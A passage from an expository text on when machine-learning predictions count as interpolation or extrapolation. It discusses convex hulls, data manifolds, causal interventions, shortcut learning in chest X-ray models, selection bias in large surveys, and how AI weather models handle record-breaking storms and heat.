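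Whether a prediction counts as interpolation or extrapolation can depend on how the inputs are written. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recounts an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network on only even numbers to return whatever number it received. It worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, but in binary every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so 7 lies outside the convex hull of any set of even numbers.

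### Near the surface on which the data lie

The usual answer to the hull argument is that real data occupy only a tiny part of the space available to them. The AI researcher François Chollet illustrates this in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* with images of 28 by 28 pixels. There are 256^784 possible images, and very few of them look like digits. The ones that do are connected. A slightly altered 7 is still a 7, and a series of small changes can turn one digit into another while every image along the way still looks like writing. Mathematicians call such a connected, lower-dimensional surface a *manifold*, and the *manifold hypothesis* is the claim that all natural data lie on one. In this sense, interpolation means filling in the surface between nearby training examples.

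Judging a new point by its resemblance to the training data can classify it differently from the hull definition. The pixel-by-pixel average of two training images of digits lies in the hull by construction, but it usually isn't a digit. If the training points lie on a circle, a new point on the circle is always outside their hull, however many there are, because a straight line between two points on a circle passes through the inside. But with 1,000 training points, there will nearly always be one very close by on either side.

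Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated an appeal to low-dimensional surfaces. They generated data along a single bent line in a high-dimensional space and found that the number of points needed for hull membership still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space containing the whole line. This is correct, but Chollet's point is about nearness along the line, not the hull. Freeborn judges that both sides are probably right, and that most neural network predictions are close to interpolation on the surface and also extrapolation from the hull.

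We need on the order of (1/r)^k training points to have one within a distance r of every place on a surface of unit size with k dimensions. For r = 0.1, that is about 100 points if k is 2 and ten billion if k is 10. The number of points needed also grows exponentially here, but with the surface's dimension k rather than with the number of pixels, 784.

Some evidence favours nearness as the better guide. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) studied the last hidden layer of typical networks, the set of numbers from which a network computes its answer. Most test cases lay inside the training hull in that layer, which is in some tension with what Balestriero and colleagues found in their network. But he also found that accuracy was more strongly related to closeness to the training data than to hull membership.

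The new 7 counts as interpolation in this sense if people have written similar sevens before. Nobody can observe the surface, so researchers infer it from data, usually with a neural network. Whether a new case counts as interpolation therefore depends partly on the model being examined. Some problems may have no such surface. Chollet gives the example of sorting a list, which he considers too discrete for smooth curve fitting.

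### Within the range the data cover

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) defines interpolation as prediction in regions where the training distribution supplies enough data, and extrapolation as prediction where it does not. Suppose the training digits all came from people who write 7 without a bar through its stem. Reading a new plain 7 is then interpolation. Reading the barred 7 common in continental Europe is extrapolation because, although it is still recognisably a digit, the program has no examples near it.

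This definition comes closest to what Efron meant. In his simulation, most of the random test days fell between training days from the same episode, while most of the late test days had no training days in their episodes. The definition also allows for degrees, since a region can have many training cases, a few or none.

A prediction can be interpolation without being "in distribution", or the reverse, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A hospital that begins to admit more old patients has a new distribution of patients, but predictions for them are not extrapolation if it has already treated many old people. A record-breaking storm may come from the same climate as every earlier storm and still be stronger than any in the training data, so predicting it requires extrapolation. Engelke and colleagues cite several studies in which AI weather models performed worse on such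 records than physics-based models.

To apply this definition, we have to decide what it means for training cases to be near a new one. Any two men in the prostate study differ in the activity levels of almost all their genes. If a measuring device drifts and one gene reads higher in every later man, the change is serious only if the model depends on that gene. So to judge whether a new man is similar enough to the earlier ones, we need some idea of which genes matter, which is again the problem of variable attribution.

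### Under the same causal conditions

In his published comment on Breiman's 2001 paper, the statistician David Cox objected that predictions are often for "quite different conditions" from those behind the existing data. For example, he asked what would happen to the number of cancers in the United States if doctors cut the medical use of X-rays by 10%. He accepted, somewhat against his inclinations, that a black box may be the better choice when new cases arise in situations just like the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. Even then, someone has to check that the model stays accurate and recalibrate it from time to time.

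In a hypothetical set of records for a million people, half had an X-ray. Of these, 2% later developed cancer, compared with 1% of the other half, for a total of 15,000 cancers. If doctors cancelled one X-ray in ten, 50,000 fewer people would have one.

| What is really happening | Cancers among the 50,000 with an X-ray | Without one | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays cause the difference | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
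| Doctors X-ray people who were already at higher risk | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Both explanations fit the records perfectly. A model trained on these records would predict a 2% risk for people who have had an X-ray and 1% for those who haven't, and it would be right under either explanation as long as doctors kept ordering X-rays as before. We cannot tell the explanations apart with a test set, whether we choose it at random or by date, or with a billion more records of the same kind.

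Predictions for the changed country still count as interpolation under the other three definitions, because everyone there resembles someone in the records, which include plenty of people of every age without an X-ray. But most people without an X-ray before the change had no medical need for one, while some of those without one afterwards would have had one if not for the new policy. In the causal sense, a prediction is interpolation only if the process that produced the inputs and outcomes still works as it did when the data were collected, with no outside intervention.

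Reading the new 7 is interpolation in this sense as long as people write addresses as they always have. If the post office prints boxes on its envelopes to make people write more clearly, we can't tell from old images how people will respond. The CPAP variable in the newborn data has the same problem. If the hospital gave this breathing support to every baby, the equation would raise their predicted risk even though they would be no sicker than before.

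To answer Cox's question, we need either information from outside the records or an assumption that the records cannot confirm. A randomised trial would supply the information, because chance rather than medical need would decide who had an X-ray. Without a trial, an analyst might compare only people with the same age, symptoms and medical history, and assume, perhaps reasonably, that among them doctors' decisions about whom to X-ray had nothing to do with the risk of cancer.

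### What a guarantee must assume

The same difficulty arises without any intervention whenever the training data leave a region empty. Any function that fits the data can be added to a second function that is zero wherever there are data and takes any values elsewhere. The sum fits the data equally well but can make different predictions in the empty region. Engelke and colleagues note that there is no information in regions without data, so every statistical guarantee there depends on additional assumptions.

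We can sometimes set limits without making any assumptions. Suppose a hospital knows what happened to 80% of its patients, of whom a quarter died, and has lost track of the rest. The missing patients could all have lived or all have died, so the overall death rate is between 20% and 40%. More records of the patients it did follow will not narrow this range. Dominitz and Manski recommend the prediction with the smallest *maximum regret*, the greatest amount by which it could fall short of the best prediction. If we measure error by its square, that prediction is 30%, the midpoint of the range.

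One common assumption is that the new distribution is close to the old one. Guarantees of this type have the form

error on new cases ≲ error on old cases + distance between the two distributions

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". More training data can reduce the error on old cases but not the distance. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, give the example of training points spread over a cube with sides of length 1 and test points spread over one with sides of length 1 + δ. In d dimensions the distance is roughly in proportion to δ√d, so with many variables even a slightly larger cube can make the guarantee useless.

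Adcock and colleagues replace closeness with smoothness. They assume that the true function is *holomorphic*, which means roughly that a power series describes it exactly around every point. If two such functions agree on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere. This rules out the trick of adding something that is zero on the training data's region and not elsewhere. Under this assumption they prove that the error can shrink towards zero even in a larger box, where the model has no training data. For a box ω times as wide as the training region in every direction, the function must satisfy

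(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) × B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Here B measures how rough the function is, ε is the limit on roughness, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the error falls as the data grow. A further condition requires the influence of later variables to fade quickly enough. With p = ½, the factor in front of B is 2.8 for a box 10% wider and 16.9 for one 50% wider, so a function must be about six times smoother for the larger extension. In experiments on aircraft wing weight and fluid flow, neural networks improved outside the training region with more data, though more slowly than inside it.

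Smooth relationships between variables are common in physics and engineering. Assuming smoothness is harder to justify for diseases or human behaviour, where a risk might jump at some threshold outside the range of the training data.

Extreme value theory, the subject of the review by Engelke and colleagues, uses an assumption about rare events instead. Above a high threshold u, it describes the chance of exceeding the threshold by a further amount t with a formula that covers most familiar distributions:

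P(X > u + t | X > u) ≈ (1 + γt/σ)^(−1/γ)

We estimate the scale σ (sigma) and the shape γ (gamma) from the largest observations. Suppose a river passes its flood mark on 1% of days and σ is 20 centimetres. If γ is almost zero, the formula becomes e^(−t/σ), and the river should rise a metre above the mark on about one day in 15,000, or once in 41 years. If γ is 0.2, it should do so once in nine years. An engineer with ten years of records could have only about 36 days above the mark to tell these cases apart, so the theory makes extrapolation possible but leaves a great deal of uncertainty.

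Drug combinations need yet another assumption. If every patient took only one drug, the data can't distinguish an effect of x₁ + x₂ from one of x₁ + x₂ + 5x₁x₂, because the last term is zero whenever either dose is. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, get round this by restricting how the drugs may interact. In its simplest form, their model is

Y = g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise)

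where g is a curve that always rises or always falls. Since the noise comes in before the curve and not after it, people who take the same single dose end up at different points along g. The spread of their outcomes therefore reveals the shape of the curve beyond the doses anyone took, and a second drug just moves a patient further along it. Under these conditions they prove that single-drug data determine the effects of combinations. If the noise came in after the curve, as in most regressions, the proof would fail. The neural networks they use in practice do not enforce all of the conditions, and single-drug data would not show whether a real pair of drugs met them.

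### Choosing a test that fits the use

Yu and Barter agreed with Efron that random splits can make a model look more accurate than it is, but they thought he had drawn the wrong conclusion about randomness. In their view, the training set should represent the data now available, and the test set should represent the cases people will use the model on. A random split makes the two sets alike in distribution but doesn't make them independent, as Efron's simulation shows. Days 101 and 102 share nearly all their informative genes, so training a model on one day helps it predict the other.

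The simulation also shows that the right split depends on how the model will be used. If a laboratory has lost the group labels for 80 scattered days and wants to recover them, the random split represents the task exactly, and the correct error rate is 19%. If the laboratory means to train a model once and use it for the next 80 days, the correct rate is 45%. If it retrains the model every evening for use the next morning, neither figure applies. It should then train on all the days up to a given one, test on the following day, and repeat. The resulting error rate would presumably fall between 19% and 45%, since most episodes under way on a given morning would have begun several days before.

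Splitting data in its existing order can also produce an absurd test. Chollet gives the example of digits sorted by class, where the first 80% of the data contains only the digits 0 to 7 and the rest only 8 and 9. He recommends shuffling such data before splitting it. For predictions about the future, such as tomorrow's weather, he advises against shuffling, because every test case should come later than the training cases.

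Distance, as well as time, can separate the training cases from the cases of interest. Efron has data on 75 exploding stars near enough for astronomers to measure their brightness directly, and the aim is to predict the brightness of much more distant ones. He suggests keeping the most distant of the 75 for the test set. This resembles the actual prediction task more closely than a random split does, although the stars of interest are further away than any of the 75.

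The choice of definition depends on the question in the same way.

| Question | Useful sense of interpolation | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| With one or two variables, does this value go beyond anything observed? | Inside the convex hull | Compare it with the training range |
| Is this particular image or text unlike the training examples? | Near the surface on which the data lie | Measure its distance from them in a learned representation |
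| How often will the model be wrong next year, or at another hospital? | Within the range the data cover | Test on later cases, or on another hospital's |
| What would happen if we changed something? | Under the same causal conditions | Run an experiment, or state and defend a causal assumption |

Efron's remark that larger training sets make prediction more interpolative uses the word in the third row's sense. He explains that he means more like his results from the random split and less like those from the early/late one. The remark would mean almost nothing in the hull sense for data with thousands of variables, since no feasible training set would bring new cases inside the hull. It would be false in the causal sense, because more records of doctors ordering X-rays as usual do not help us learn what would happen if they ordered fewer.

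## What changes when a training set grows

A training set can gain more cases from the population it already covers, more variables for each case, or cases from other populations. Efron does not distinguish between these when he refers to "ever larger training sets", but they affect attribution differently. More cases from the same population usually make attribution easier.

### More cases from the same population

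The standard error of an average or a regression coefficient shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. Prediction may gain much less, as we can see by extending the example of the 25 measurements:

| Measurements | Squared error in estimating the mean | Squared error in predicting the next measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |

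The estimate of the mean becomes 400 times more accurate, but the prediction improves by less than 4%.

Attribution improves as well. In Efron's idealised gene study, with 10,000 real genes among a million null ones, the effect size Δ grows in proportion to √n if we add people. Suppose we list every gene that is more likely to be real than null. On average, the list will contain:

| People | Δ | Real genes listed | Null genes listed |
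|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 2 | 960 | 480 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 9,430 | 310 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.02 |

Efron cites a real example, a genome study of blood vessels in the eye. In *Four Novel Loci (19q13, 6q24, 12q24, and 5q14) Influence the Microcirculation*, Ikram, Sim and colleagues (2010) examined about 2.2 million variants, places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. For each variant, they estimated how much vessel width changed with each copy of the rarer letter. Their p-value threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ was strict enough that they expected only 0.11 false alarms in all. The 179 variants that passed were in five places on the genome, and all were associated with the width of the venules, the smallest veins.

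The data came from four existing groups of participants, so we can compare the results before and after pooling, which Efron's own examples do not allow. These are the p-values for the leading variant in each place:

| Place on the genome | Largest group alone (6,317 people) | All four groups (15,358 people) | Confirmed in 6,652 other people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19q13 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Yes |
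| 6q24 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹² | Yes |
| 12q24 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |
| 5q14 | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Yes |
| 8p23 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | No |

Only the first of these variants passed the threshold in any single group, so three of the four confirmed discoveries depended on the larger sample. The first variant's standard error fell from 0.36 micrometres in the largest group to 0.23 in all four combined, as the 1/√n rule predicts. The location that was not confirmed had supplied 70 of the 179 variants. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so those 70 were closer to one error than to 70 separate ones, and the total of 179 overstates how much was found.

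For the same reason, the study identified places on the genome rather than particular causes. Ikram and colleagues warn that their variants may only lie near the ones that affect the vessels. The five places explained just 1.0–3.2% of the variation in venule width, so they would be nearly useless for predicting one person's measurement. In the prostate study, by contrast, the random forest predicted very well but gave no trustworthy list of genes.

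No variant passed the significance threshold for the arterioles, the smallest arteries, although the analysis covered the same people and variants. The effects may have been too small to detect in 15,358 people. A follow-up, *Genetic Loci for Retinal Arteriolar Microcirculation*, therefore added another group of participants.

### More variables for each case

Efron writes that "the power of discovery decreases as the list of predictors grows". Testing a million variables unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% level would produce about 50,000 false positives, so the analyst has to set a stricter threshold, which makes real effects harder to detect.

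More cases can make up for this, and the number needed grows much more slowly than the number of variables. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, we need a number of cases proportional to (c + 0.84)², where c is the score that a variable must reach. For a single variable tested at the 5% level, c is 1.96. For a million variables, each tested at 0.05 divided by a million, c is 5.45, and we need about five times as many cases. For 100 million variables, we need a little over six times as many as for one.

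Extra variables do more damage if we use Janson's stricter definition, which asks whether a variable matters once we know all the others. Adding a second variable that has a correlation of r with the first multiplies the standard error of the first one's coefficient by about

1/√(1 − r²)

In a linear regression with two predictors, a correlation of 0.9 between them multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by 2.3, compared with uncorrelated predictors. A correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by 7.1, and we would need about 50 times as many cases to recover the original precision. A hospital that added a second, nearly identical measure of birthweight to its records would find it much harder to tell what either measure contributes.

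Pure prediction algorithms also create new variables. In one of Efron's examples, 164 men took a cholesterol drug, and the only input was how much of the intended dose each man had taken. Efron gave the algorithms eight versions of this number, and a random forest then makes a new yes-or-no variable at every split. A data set with many more rows than columns can therefore still lead to a model with very many variables.

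Extra variables often help prediction, since these algorithms can combine many weak predictors. But they do not generally make prediction more interpolative, because each new variable is another way a new case can differ from the old ones. Efron describes growth that makes prediction more interpolative and attribution harder. Of the three kinds of growth, only mixing populations regularly does both.

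### Cases from other populations

Suppose two hospitals each supply 100 chest X-rays to train a model. At hospital A, 80 of the patients are sick, and the scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. At hospital B, 20 are sick, and the scanner prints no mark. We then use the model at hospital C.

| | Sick | Healthy | Mark? | Correct if we predict illness from the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
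| Hospital A | 80 | 20 | Yes | 80 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 80 | No | 80 |
| Hospital C (new) | 20 | 80 | Yes | 20 |

The mark predicts illness with 80% accuracy in the training data. Yet it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital, because every image from A has it and none from B does. At C, its accuracy is only 20%. The link between the mark and illness is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in a particular dataset without reflecting a real connection.

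More X-rays from A and B would make correct attribution harder. The rate of illness is 60 percentage points higher among marked images than unmarked ones, with a standard error of about 5.7 points. With 10,000 images from each hospital, the standard error would fall to about 0.57 points, and an analyst who mistook the mark for a sign of disease would be more confident in that mistake.

Adding the right hospitals solves the problem. If C joins the training set, half of the marked images come from sick patients, against 20% of the unmarked ones, so the mark is still informative, but less so. If we also add a hospital D that has no mark and 80% sick patients, the rate is 50% with or without the mark, so the mark no longer helps predict which patients are sick. Real hospitals will not cancel out this exactly, but if marks are unrelated to how sick a hospital's patients are, any chance correlation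 between the two tends to shrink as the number of hospitals grows. More X-rays from the same hospitals don't have this effect, because each hospital counts as only one observation, however many X-rays it contributes.

Adding more hospitals does not help in the same way if each has its own mark, because the model can then learn a separate rate of illness for each hospital in the training set. None of these rates applies to a new hospital.

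### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found a similar problem in real X-rays. They trained neural networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They used images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, only for testing. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, in which the network rated the patient with pneumonia as more likely to have it.

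| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 80.2 | 71.7 | 86.2 | 75.6 |
| NIH | 69.5 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| Both | 80.5 | 73.3 | 93.1 | 81.5 |

The network trained on both scored 93.1% on the combined test set, but no more than 80.5% within either hospital. Many pairs in the combined set match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank these pairs correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 86.1%. The team trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

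Mixing the hospitals may not have made the network worse, however. It scored higher in Indiana than either network trained on one hospital, although the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so this advantage could be due to chance. Mixing more clearly harmed the evaluation, since anyone who relied on the 93.1% would have greatly overestimated how well the network would perform at a new hospital.

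To isolate the effect of unequal pneumonia rates, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score on both together | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9 | 68.3 |
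| 1% | 9% | 80.7 | 70.3 |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9 | 73.2 |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0 | 65.0 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9 | 64.1 |

When the rates were equal, the score on the combined test set was a good guide to the score in Indiana. As the rates moved apart, the combined score rose and the Indiana score fell. Each fall in the Indiana score is uncertain on its own, again because of the 39 cases, but all the changes were in the same direction.

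In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often adding a second hospital's training data does harm. Using four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels, they trained one network on one hospital's data and another on that data plus a second hospital's, then tested both networks on patients from the two hospitals. They divided these patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies. Adding the second hospital lowered this figure in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though it made the training data more like the test data. When they kept the total number of images fixed, adding the second hospital lowered the figure in 51% of comparisons.

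In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed from their hospital and fell for the others, as we would expect if the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut. But some of the falls may reflect the networks diagnosing the disease less often. For pneumonia, the median accuracy in the worst group was 16%, presumably because a network trained on a rare disease classifies nearly every patient as healthy.

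One remedy is to balance the data by leaving out healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the two rates match. In the invented example, this means dropping 75 of B's 80 healthy patients. Compton and colleagues found that balancing improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, but the balanced pair of hospitals beat the original hospital alone in only 33 of them. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the second hospital had helped, probably because it threw away data. It was most useful when the hospitals' rates of disease were very different.

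Even data from one hospital can be a mixture of different sources. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common among patients on the wards (41.1%) than among those in the emergency department (32.8%), and the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Zech and colleagues trained a network that distinguished the two departments' portable X-rays without error.

Some shortcuts would remain however many hospitals were added to the training set. Doctors use portable scanners for patients who are too unstable to go to the radiology department, and these patients may well have higher rates of pneumonia at every hospital. If so, a model that relied on evidence of a portable scanner could predict well at new hospitals. It would still be wrong to list the scanner among the signs of pneumonia, and the doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knew the patient was very ill.

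The genome study also combined several populations, but Ikram and colleagues guarded against this kind of error. They included only white participants, checked for hidden differences in ancestry, and estimated each variant's effect within each group before averaging the results. A variant would not have been identified merely because it was more common in a group with wider venules. This supports Efron's view that attribution works best in a narrowly defined population and shows that a large data set can meet that condition.

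### Why a million people can be worse than a thousand

A data set can also misrepresent a single population, if some of its members are more likely than others to be included. This is the reason for the folklore that Efron repeats about surveys of a million people. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

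Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity we want to average, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample, coded as 1 for people in it and 0 for everyone else. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. It assumes that people's recorded answers are right, but nothing about how they came to be in the sample.

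A simple random sample of size m has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives the *effective sample size*, the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

m ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

Suppose 1% of the 231.6 million people eligible to vote in the 2016 US election, or about 2.3 million, had answered a poll. From a large online survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, the poll's effective sample size would be 0.01/(0.99 × 0.005²), or about 400.

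Even this tiny correlation can bias a poll by several points. If half of the voters support Trump, it corresponds to response rates of 0.95% among his supporters and 1.05% among the others. The poll would put his support at 47.5% instead of 50%, and the usual calculation would give a margin of error of only 0.07 points. A larger poll with the same imbalance would report the same wrong figure with an even smaller margin.

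With a million respondents from the same population, the formula gives an effective sample size of only 1,000 when the correlation is about 0.002. In an evenly divided population, this happens if one side is 6.5% more likely to respond than the other, for example if 446 of every 100,000 people on one side respond and 418 on the other. Few surveys of volunteers can rule out an imbalance that small, and researchers can't detect it from the sample itself because it includes only people who responded.

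Efron complains about a popular book on big data that dismissed random samples and recommended collecting everything, or "n = all". The formula gives an error of zero when the data cover the whole population (f = 1), and Efron concedes that the book's examples were narrowly defined populations, such as all the manholes in Manhattan. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) warns against extending this reasoning to data sets that are very large but incomplete. A data set that covers half of the population, with a correlation of 0.05, has an effective sample size of 400, even if that half contains 115 million people.

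In two surveys of vaccination in India, for example, the larger one was less accurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares both with official records from May to September 2021. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, overstated the share of adults who had received a first dose by an average of 37 percentage points. The smaller, designed survey, with a median of 2,700 respondents, overstated it by an average of 14 points.

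Meng's formula concerns averages over a population, and he left predictions about individuals to a later paper. But selection can also make attribution wrong while predictions remain accurate. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have a fever and 100 have a broken leg, including 10 who have both, so the two conditions are unrelated. A clinic sees only the 190 people with at least one of them. Of these patients, 10% of those with a broken leg have a fever, as does everyone without a broken leg. A model that predicts a fever whenever there is no broken leg is right for 95% of the clinic's patients, and it will be just as accurate for new patients there. In the whole town, it would be right for 18% of people. A million records from such clinics would only make the false connection between broken legs and fevers look more certain.

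### Collections from the web

Developers of large language and image models collect text and pictures from much of the web, which both adds cases and mixes populations. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) describe the general strategy as collecting enough data to turn a problem into interpolation. They believe successes in speech recognition and computer vision rest on this strategy, but that it is harder to follow in much of science and engineering, partly because data are often limited.

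In a small example, they also trained a neural network 1,000 times on noisy points from a simple curve, with inputs between 20 and 40 and different random starting weights each time. All the networks fit well in that range. Over the wider range from 0 to 50, the typical error varied from 29 to 185, depending on the starting weights. It was therefore impossible to tell from the good fits between 20 and 40 which networks would be accurate outside that range.

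It can be hard to tell which topics have too few examples in a web collection. In a collection of a billion documents, a topic that occurs in one document per thousand has a million examples, while one that occurs in one per 100 million has ten. If the collection grows tenfold and its mix stays the same, the rare topic will have 100 examples, or fewer distinct ones if some of the new documents are copies. Questions about the rare topic may still require extrapolation, whereas those about the common topic needed only interpolation even before the collection grew. An average score hides this difference if most of the test questions are about common topics.

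The training set may also contain some of the test questions. Suppose a model was trained on 20% of them and answers all of those correctly, but answers only 60% of the others correctly. Its score is 68%, which overstates its ability to answer new questions by eight points. To measure the 60%, researchers must search the training data for every test question, including reworded and translated versions.

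Researchers could expose the shortcut in the hospital studies because each X-ray was labeled with its hospital. They could test one hospital at a time, balance disease rates across hospitals, or hold one hospital out for the final test. People often copy text and pictures from one web page to another without recording the origin, so an analyst who suspects a similar shortcut in web data may not know which sources to compare.

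## How current systems perform beyond their training data

The most direct way to test extrapolation is to remove one kind of case from the training set, retrain the model, and test it on cases of that kind. Researchers rarely do this with large models because retraining is expensive. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did it for tropical cyclones (also called hurricanes or typhoons) in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025).

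### Removing the strongest storms

FourCastNet is a neural network that uses the current state of the world's atmosphere to predict its state six hours later. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days. The network learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The researchers measured a storm's strength by the lowest air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa); lower pressure means a stronger storm. They trained five networks on each of five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

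| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms (below 970 hPa) |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random part removed, but no strong storms | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms removed (below 988 hPa, roughly Categories 3–5) | Barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed in the western Pacific only | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

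The second and third versions were the same size, so a smaller amount of data did not cause the failure in the third row. A lack of low-pressure examples did not cause it either, since these networks' training data included equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. Strong tropical storms in another ocean were much more useful examples.

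For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the team made 255 forecasts with each version, using five networks and 51 slightly different starting conditions. Lee reached Category 5 in nearly all the forecasts from the full version. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days, which would make it a moderate Category 3 storm.

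These forecasts agreed on the wrong answer, so the disagreement that forecasters often treat as a sign of uncertainty was absent. By contrast, the errors of the small networks that Kutz and colleagues trained varied widely outside their training range. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem with Lee either. All the versions forecast everyday weather about equally well, and the one trained without strong storms forecast the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the one trained on the full data.

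### A local record with precedents elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai. GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the maximum for that area in its training data was 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked whether GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, a process they call *translocation*.

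Researchers trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped rainfall from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the records for Dubai unchanged. The model then forecast only slightly more than 30 mm for the 2024 storm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure pattern correctly. Its original forecast had evidently relied on rainfall data from other places.

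The experiment is weaker evidence that GraphCast could not have extrapolated, because the altered data trained it to predict no more than 30 mm for storms of this kind, which is different from giving it no examples of stronger ones. The cyclone study tested extrapolation more directly by removing the strong storms altogether.

A model can underpredict an extreme event even when its training data includes a stronger one. Sun and colleagues also examined five storms that each brought 90 mm or more of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30–60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. This is partly because neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, so they tend to smooth out intense local rain.

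### How to score a record-breaking forecast

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and two other AI models with the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A temperature or wind speed counted as a record if it went beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for that place and calendar month. The AI models were mostly more accurate than the physics-based model across all weather, but less accurate on records. They also underestimated record heat more when it broke the old record by a larger margin, which Zhang and colleagues took as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

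However, a perfect forecast of the average would show the same pattern. Models trained to minimise squared error predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the best possible forecast for certain days is 38°C, and actual temperatures are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. If the record is 40°C, 16% of these days will break it, with an average temperature of 41.1°C. The forecast is therefore 3.1 degrees too low on average for those days, and 4.7 degrees too low for days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees. The error grows with the margin because we selected the days by their outcomes.

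Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record. The physics-based model still did better. But it simulates one possible future, while the AI models predict an average of possible futures, so the test still compared two different kinds of forecast.

A fairer comparison uses *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 30%. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if not. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. Because the score includes every day, it penalises false alarms as well as missed records.

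Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared ensembles in this way for 2022:

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
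| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

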